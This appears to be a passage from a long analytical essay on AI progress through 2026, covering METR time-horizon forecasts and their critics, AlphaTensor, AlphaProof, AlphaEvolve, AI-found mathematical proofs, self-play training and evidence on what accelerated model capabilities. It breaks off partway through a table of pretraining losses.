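The second forecast has a clearer test, since Schrittwieser based it on GDPval. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons, and in March 2026 it reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Ties count in the model's favour, so parity is a little above 50%. It would be 60% if a fifth of the comparisons were ties. At 83%, the model is ahead unless about two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. By this measure the forecast came true about nine months early.

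However, each GDPval task comes with a complete description and requires a single piece of work. The benchmark leaves out much of what makes someone an expert, such as finding out what a client really needs or noticing that the task is the wrong one. METR's November tests came closer to measuring these skills. METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Schrittwieser was right about well-specified work in a wide range of occupations, but no comparable result shows that a model matches experts when the work includes deciding what to do.

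### Is half good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, thinks people read far too much into the chart. When Mythos Preview appeared on it, he objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that the central problem with generative AI is reliability. He argued that METR's tasks may have little room left to measure progress at a 50% success rate, but have plenty at 80% and more at 95%.

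If β were still 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. The 99% horizon may be the most relevant for work where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

However, this mostly affects when models will reach a given level of reliability, not how fast they are improving. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, it trails by two doublings, or about nine months at the pace since 2023. The 99% horizon would trail by 6.6 doublings, or 2.4 years. Marcus is right that nobody has the data to show that the 99% horizon follows the same trend. METR says that measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could then distort the result.

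People aren't fully reliable on these tasks either. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed percentage, and suggests that models could reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives these rates little weight because the people it hired had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The true human rate is probably higher than half, so the comparison probably overstates how well models do relative to people.

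Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised the design of the measure a year earlier. Marcus wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that only some of the graph made sense. One weak point is the use of human time to measure difficulty. This works fairly well within METR's set of tasks, where a straight line against the logarithm of human time explains 83% of the variation in average success, but it can fail for other kinds of task. Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. Most people can do this, but we can't infer from a 16-hour horizon in software whether an AI can. METR itself expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined.

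Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement comes from conventional software around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its work. The models METR tested had code tools from the start, so those tools can't explain the whole trend. But METR now chooses among several sets of supporting software for each model, including the makers' own coding products. A longer time horizon may therefore reflect better software as well as more RL or a better model.

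METR itself lists many of the same limitations. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2, and each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates rose at similar speeds on messier and cleaner tasks, which is some reassurance about the trend, but none of the tasks scored above 8.

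The people METR hired also started each task without any background. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's chart can do work that would take a newcomer a day but might take someone who knows the code between half an hour and an hour and a half.

### An S-curve and the next model

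In February 2026, Ge and colleagues from the Wharton School made the most direct challenge to the exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025. On METR's original tasks, the best model at that point, o3, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4 reached 109 minutes in July. The curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, so these horizons imply a ceiling of roughly 3.1 to 3.6 hours.

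The S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes on past data, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable. They had fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. If a curve predicts twice the true horizon, the squared error in minutes is about 29 for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, and about 30,000 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes. A fit in minutes therefore gives the newest models about a thousand times as much weight as GPT-4, while a fit to logarithms weights them equally.

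In December, seven weeks before the paper, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This was well above the implied ceiling, but Opus 4.5 wasn't among the 15 models. The estimate's confidence interval went down to 110 minutes, so it could not have ruled out the S-curve by itself. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ruled it out two weeks after the paper appeared, since even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and the one for GPT-5 by 55%, far too little to explain Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

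METR's original exponential also predicted poorly. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives only 3.3 hours a year later. Opus 4.6's result was evidence for a faster exponential, or something steeper than an exponential, rather than for the trend that Ge and colleagues had criticised.

Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's time horizon as the product of a base ability and a reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. The base curve reached its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. A simplified version shows how several S-curves can look like one exponential. If three technologies each double the horizon every year, it grows eightfold a year. As they level off one by one, growth falls to fourfold, then to twofold, and then stops unless someone invents a fourth technology.

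This model gave much the same forecast as METR's exponential until July 2026 and then fell below it, so results from early 2026 can't distinguish between them. METR's November update, the first real test, found continuing exponential improvement in some capabilities, though a few months are hardly enough to see a curve level off. Ge and colleagues said that the long-run answer depended on whether there would be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be predicted by extrapolating a curve.

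They had also said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and still argues that the midpoint has passed. By then, the models of early 2026 had made that claim harder to defend.

### Why several shapes fit

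The weaker claim, that more than one shape fits the data, has held up much better. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, using a statistical model that also estimates how hard each task is. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well. Although the curves were similar over the past, their forecasts differed greatly. The exponential curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate.

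A simple calculation shows why the past trend is so little help. It assumes a horizon that starts at one hour and would double at regular intervals without a ceiling, then adds a ceiling of 1,000 or 100 hours.

| Doublings so far | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 hours | 15.8 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 7 | 128 hours | 114 hours | 56 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

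The best models METR had measured by the summer of 2026 were in the first row. To detect a 100-hour ceiling there, METR would have to distinguish 13.9 hours from 16, but its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With that ceiling, models would never reach a month of human work, about 167 hours, while on the curve without a ceiling they eventually would.

METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. It also points out that when an S-curve is fitted only to early data, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to believe any particular ceiling, including the one Ge and colleagues found. But a ceiling could still exist, and since early data can't reliably show where it is, they also can't support extending an exponential far beyond them.

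### How long does an unexplained trend last?

If the data can't settle the curve's shape, forecasters need another basis for their predictions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually levels off but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when. He recalls that forecasters have repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off within a year or so, and that the UN has repeatedly predicted an end to declines in birth rates that then continued. He puts the Wharton paper first in his list of such mistakes.

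For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, by which a process will typically continue for about as long as it already has. He uses a Pareto distribution, under which a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of

T / (T + s)

of lasting at least another s years. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T equal to 7. The trend then has an even chance of lasting another seven years, and a 22% chance of ending within two.

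The answer depends heavily on which trend the rule is applied to. The faster doubling since 2024 was only about two years old in early 2026, so under the same formula it had a 50% chance of ending within the next two years. Someone could accept Alexander's rule and still expect growth to return to the seven-month doubling time fairly soon.

Alexander's examples are also all cases in which people predicted a levelling-off too early, so they are a fair warning but don't show how often such predictions are wrong. He himself mentions the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped rising.

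He says the best forecasts come from understanding the process, and the compute trend OpenAI published in 2018 is a good example. The trend was then about five and a half years old, so Lindy's law would have given it a 27% chance of ending within two years. Carey calculated from its cost that it could last only a few more years, and it had probably broken by the time GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Nobody has an equally simple calculation for the time horizon, because METR's chart measures an output, which the cost of the inputs limits only indirectly.

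### Slope and level

The doubling time is the most robust number on the chart. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. He allowed for error in the times for tasks that few people had completed, and in METR's estimates for tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

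The horizons themselves were much less certain. Taking people's failed attempts into account lengthened them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect all models equally, so it wouldn't change the slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then underestimate the length of the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

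Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem with METR's formula, which assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Models found 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

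GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that increase fell in the easy stretch of the scale, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in those years. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. The easy stretch can't explain this later growth, because the scale is much more reliable in this range.

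A forecast depends on both the slope and the starting level. Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. The table below starts instead from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shows the time to reach the same horizon if growth stays exponential.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
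|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 35 months | 26 months | 9 months |
| 131 days | 22 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |

The dates range from the summer of 2026 to early 2029. Uncertainty about a single model contributes as much to that spread as the choice of trend does. The table does not include curved trends.

Longer tasks would narrow the range, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. The human attempts behind the original chart took 2,529 hours. If METR wanted three people to complete each month-long task, that many hours would cover only five tasks.

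## 2022–2026: Looking for a Move 37 outside games

People often call a striking AI result in science or mathematics a "Move 37", after AlphaGo's unexpected move against Lee Sedol. The name fits if the result is correct, surprised experts, and was found by a program through learning or search instead of copying human work. Mathematics suits this test because computers can check many of the proofs. But a result that meets all three conditions can still be weak evidence about RL, since the program's success may come from a long search at inference or from better pretraining.

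### AlphaTensor

Matrices are grids of numbers, and neural networks do most of their arithmetic by multiplying them. The usual method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven, and applying it twice over multiplies 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. This was the first improvement on 49 in that arithmetic in 50 years.

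The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones, which can be split again in the same way. A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be split five times, so multiplying two of them takes 47⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or 19% fewer.

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for an algorithm into a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a simple piece, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros are left. The player loses a point for every move, so the shortest algorithm gets the best score. AlphaTensor played much as AlphaZero did, but it usually had more than 10¹² possible moves, compared with hundreds in Go.

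AlphaTensor passes the test, though on a narrow problem. Any game that reaches zero gives a correct algorithm, and the network had no human algorithms to copy. It learned from its own games and from 5 million artificial examples that the team made by adding up random pieces. It also found more than 14,000 different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, where mathematicians had known only Strassen's. Communications of the ACM called the work a breakthrough, but then more theoretical than practical.

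AlphaTensor was not pretrained on text. The contributions of RL and search are harder to separate, because it learned from the results of its own searches.

### AlphaProof's training loop

AlphaZero had exact rules, a fixed starting position and an opponent of its own strength. Mathematics has exact rules when written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof needed substitutes for the starting position and the opponent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes these substitutes in detail.

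In AlphaProof, a position is the state of an unfinished proof, with the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic, a short command that might simplify an expression or split a goal in two. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. The search then chooses among the tactics with a formula close to AlphaGo's. If a tactic belongs to a proof that should take *n* more steps, its Q is

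Q = γ^(n − 1)

where γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.9, for example, a tactic scores 0.81 when three steps remain and 0.39 when ten do, so the search prefers short proofs.

Proving "A and B" requires proving both A and B. When a tactic splits a goal this way, AlphaProof rates the position by its hardest part and tends to work on that part first, because proving the easier part doesn't help if the harder one can't be proved.

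Before RL, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so it did not start from random play. To get enough starting positions for RL, the team used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the first translation was correct 60% of the time. The mistakes did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

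In the RL loop that followed, a program called the matchmaker picked a statement, decided at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it, and set a limit on the search. AlphaProof searched until it succeeded or hit the limit, and Lean checked the result. The network trained on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, with human proofs making up 10% of each batch, and the improved network guided the next searches. Unlike AlphaZero, which also learned from lost games, AlphaProof discarded its failed attempts.

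The matchmaker kept problems near AlphaProof's level, as an evenly matched opponent does in a game. It favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, gave low priority to those AlphaProof always or never solved, and allowed longer searches after failures. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for the main RL stage.

### Search, and RL during the exam

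Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with further RL | 53.9% | 45.5% |
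| 500 TPU-days, with further RL | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 points on each test. The last two rows show results from a different method, test-time RL. For each hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variations, such as simpler cases or possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then runs its whole training loop on those variations and the original problem, which produces a network specialised in that problem.

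The network is learning while it works on the question, so RL compute is harder to separate from inference compute. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems take as much compute as the main RL stage.

Search could not have replaced the main RL stage. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations, and earlier versions never reached that level even with far more simulations. Pretraining's contribution is less clear because every version on that chart had been pretrained.

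At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days to find each solution, far longer than contestants get.

AlphaProof found the proofs itself, and they were correct. This was a surprising achievement for a computer, but mathematicians learned nothing new from the proofs because contest problems already have solutions. The blogger lemmata thought the medium and hard problems AlphaProof missed were the ones that needed more creativity, and wondered whether it might do better in 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that a different kind of system, a general-purpose reasoning model, had scored 35 points at that year's IMO, enough for gold.

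### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a language model to rewrite programs. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more rewriting. AlphaEvolve has no RL loop of its own and the model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from search at inference, on top of the model's earlier pretraining and RL.

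Working on the same problem as AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, again beating 49. It also sped up a piece of Gemini's code by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to the announcement quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

The matrix result meets the test about as well as AlphaTensor's did. The faster code was useful but hardly a Move 37, since engineers expect to find such savings if they look hard enough. AlphaEvolve also depends on people to write the test that scores each program. METR similarly argues that even when a discovery seems to need no expert prompting, the expertise may lie in the choice of problem, the training or the checking.

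### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics. METR's note lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable. It also lists a non-sofic group that OpenAI's Astra constructed. Nobody had been sure that these algebraic objects existed. A counterexample to a famous conjecture is about the clearest record of surprise that mathematics offers, because the conjecture shows what people expected.

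The most famous result followed on 8 September. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They proved that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid, the equations describing its flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 agents running on an advanced unreleased model.

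The agents took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write the proof in Lean and check it. The output for this problem was about 130 billion tokens, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison. That is about two-thirds of the maximum DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have written in its whole RL run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

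The proof is correct, and it astonished mathematicians. Whether the agents found the idea themselves is disputed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had just solved the related Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted the method they were using on Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler equations by a completely different method. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's.

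People also steered the search. According to OpenAI, staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler result to start from, and used its coding tool Codex to share each group's best ideas with the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. AlphaGo had no such help during its games, so the comparison with Move 37 is weak on this point, whoever is right about the method.

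OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October is better evidence of what the model could do alone. They cover 372 families of results from roughly 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9% if each family answers one problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that most followed one fixed procedure and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing, and one of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

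Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, which settles whether they are correct. OpenAI expects that some of the others contain errors. It did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had. Nobody could say for all 372 families whether experts were surprised. Some of the results very probably deserve the name Move 37, but the release is more impressive for its breadth than for any one idea.

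Most of the improvement must have come from training a better model rather than from search, because earlier models could also think for three hours and did not solve hundreds of open problems. OpenAI said in September that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI has not said how it divided the training between pretraining and RL. It has since linked its mathematics results to lower pretraining loss, so crediting them all to RL would be a mistake.

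### Has discovery sped up?

In a note published on 14 August 2026, METR examined whether discovery as a whole has become faster, which famous examples can't show. It looked for a change of slope in long records of discoveries, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in computer security. METR counted newly disclosed vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use, in several widely used programs.

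| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39, 5 August | 11× | At least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5× | 1.3% |

The last column probably understates AI's part, since nobody has to say how they found a flaw. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose 45%, while the number that attackers used rose only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw after it is discovered, so the gap may still close.

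In mathematics, METR thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But more papers need not mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined arXiv papers in June and found that they did not seem to contain more theorems or other results each. METR therefore also checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. AI had helped solve three of these in 2026, counting one that was half-solved. METR called this weak evidence of an acceleration.

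METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress. It tracked seven measures, including the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the best theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate. The matrix bound last improved in 2024, and people made every improvement to it. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found better methods only for matrices of particular sizes.

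The difference is puzzling, because a program can check a faster algorithm at least as easily as a proof. METR suggests that companies may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that models may be worse at finding faster algorithms, or that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Secrecy seems plausible for methods of training AI, which are valuable to competitors, but less plausible for chess programs.

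The mathematics part of the note was soon out of date. It listed six Millennium problems as open, and OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof less than four weeks later. The October manuscripts then answered hundreds of open questions at once. By comparison, mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's well-known list of 100. The rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems, but "likely" is now too cautious for the acceleration in mathematics.

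### Self-play without a board

AlphaProof's developers had to supply 80 million problems. A language model that wrote its own problems might keep learning without a supplied set, much as AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to propose tasks and to solve them.

Their tasks are about short computer programs. The model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that would make the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The computer can check every answer, so nobody has to supply a solution.

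The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The reward is 0.75 for a task the model solves in two attempts out of eight, 0.125 for one it solves in seven, and zero for one it always or never solves. This keeps the tasks near the limit of the model's ability, as playing an equal opponent does in Go.

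The method raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although all the practice was on code. Comparable models trained on human-collected code problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more, improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. As with R1-Zero, "Zero" refers only to the RL stage. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

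Later work found that the gains tend to run out. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero, a similar system with separate models for proposing and solving, stopped improving after a few rounds. This is partly because the reward for proposing a task is the same whether the task is hard because it contains a useful idea or because it is long and convoluted. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) adds that the proposed problems stop becoming usefully different early on, and that the usual measures of variety, which compare wording, do not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the same sort of failure a "diversity illusion".

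In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the reward for proposing problems. Their system starts from about 3,300 theorems in Lean. For each theorem it has not yet proved, the model writes a simpler related problem. A second copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated that problem is. The reward for proposing the problem is its difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the invented problems had conclusions of the form "this or that", which made them complicated but not useful.

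With the Guide, learning continued for 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues fitted the same S-curve that Khatri and colleagues had used and estimated a ceiling 7% higher than with RL alone. Their 7-billion-parameter model also solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts. But the smaller model had trained on these same theorems and made up to 1,600 attempts at each, so the 7% gain over RL alone is the fairer measure. That gain is useful but modest.

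Filtering the training tasks may matter even more than rewarding them well. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a strict filter on proposed tasks kept training stable under every reward tested, and none of those rewards was enough without the filter. The filter keeps nonsense out of a language model's training data, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

Outside code and formal mathematics, such a filter is much harder to build. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play on open-ended writing using only the model's own feedback, and reports improvement. But a model can't easily correct a mistake that it also makes as a judge, and there are no rules like Go's to determine whether an essay succeeds.

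### Learning from experience alone

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, want to go further and have AI learn from experience instead of human data. In a joint paper, which the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) discusses, they argue that human text contains what people already know, while a system that acts and sees the consequences can produce new data that get better as the system improves. Fortune (2026) describes Silver as one of RL's most dogmatic proponents, who often argued that it was the only way for AI to surpass human knowledge.

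Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue this at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company plans to use no pre-training and no imitation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round. Three of the researchers it has since hired worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new RL algorithms. The company is working with NVIDIA on hardware and software for large-scale RL.

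Schrittwieser, who worked with Silver on MuZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, favours pretraining followed by RL. AlphaProof supports his view, since it learned from 300 billion tokens of text before RL. Pretraining is the best known remedy for the lack of early rewards that made MuZero fail at *Montezuma's Revenge*. The proofs of 2026 also weaken the claim that imitation keeps a system within human knowledge, because the models that produced them first learned to predict human text and still solved problems that no human had solved.

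AlphaGo Zero's success without human games remains the best evidence for Silver's side. Pretraining could hold a system back by steering it towards human approaches. The success of language models doesn't rule this out, because nobody has trained a comparably broad system without human text.

To do that, Silver needs a suitable training environment as well as a good algorithm. Huang and Lin write that the system will learn "in a world built to teach it". For Go, that world was a short set of rules. For mathematics, DeepMind spent more compute on preparing the problems than on learning from them. An environment for learning everything would have to include subjects in which no program can yet distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

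## Late 2026: What sped progress up

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, and researchers have offered four explanations. Developers did far more RL, pretrained better base models, used more compute for inference, and began to use AI in their own research. These causes overlap. If a company uses AI to write better RL problems, the gains come from both RL and the use of AI in research, so nobody can divide the speedup into separate shares that add up to 100%. But each explanation implies a different pattern in when progress sped up, at which companies, and on which tests. By December 2026, companies and outside evaluators had published enough to check for some of these patterns.

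### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used one line for reasoning models and a second for the rest.

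Any flexible curve can fit past data, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

The first three measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, and the pair of separate lines fit best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. On each single measure, though, several curves that keep getting steeper fit about as well, and the data up to April are consistent with both patterns. The difference matters because two lines describe one change of pace, while a steepening curve describes an acceleration that is still going on, as one would expect if AI were increasingly improving itself.

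A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, showing no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such limits. If that explains the lack of acceleration, WeirdML is evidence that RL caused the speed-up on the other measures, since better pretraining should have helped on WeirdML too. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope could easily go undetected. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply, and the speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

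The timing of the speedup fits RL only roughly. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its preview of o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated speedup in the ECI. That estimate could be off by five months because so few models set records.

The models that did not reason at length are a better check. In Epoch AI's data, their best score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 (GPT-4o) to 135.8 in February 2025 (Gemini 2.0 Flash), or about 9.5 points a year. The overall frontier has since risen by about 14 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 7 points a year, so the non-reasoning models had sped up only a little. But the margins of error are wide, and the true rise between those two models could be anywhere from 2 to 13 points.

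Epoch AI also warns that the "reasoning model" category combines several changes. Within a few months, developers started doing more RL, models started writing out their reasoning, and inference compute went up. Comparing reasoning models with other models can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Three scores from the same pretraining

The clearest evidence for RL comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, he published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI two weeks earlier.

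Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.90, or 41%. At a loss of 0.76 the figure is 47%. Developers measure this before RL starts, so RL can't affect it. If two models have the same pretraining loss and very different abilities, the difference probably comes from something that happened after pretraining.

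Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores, and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the loss for each model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

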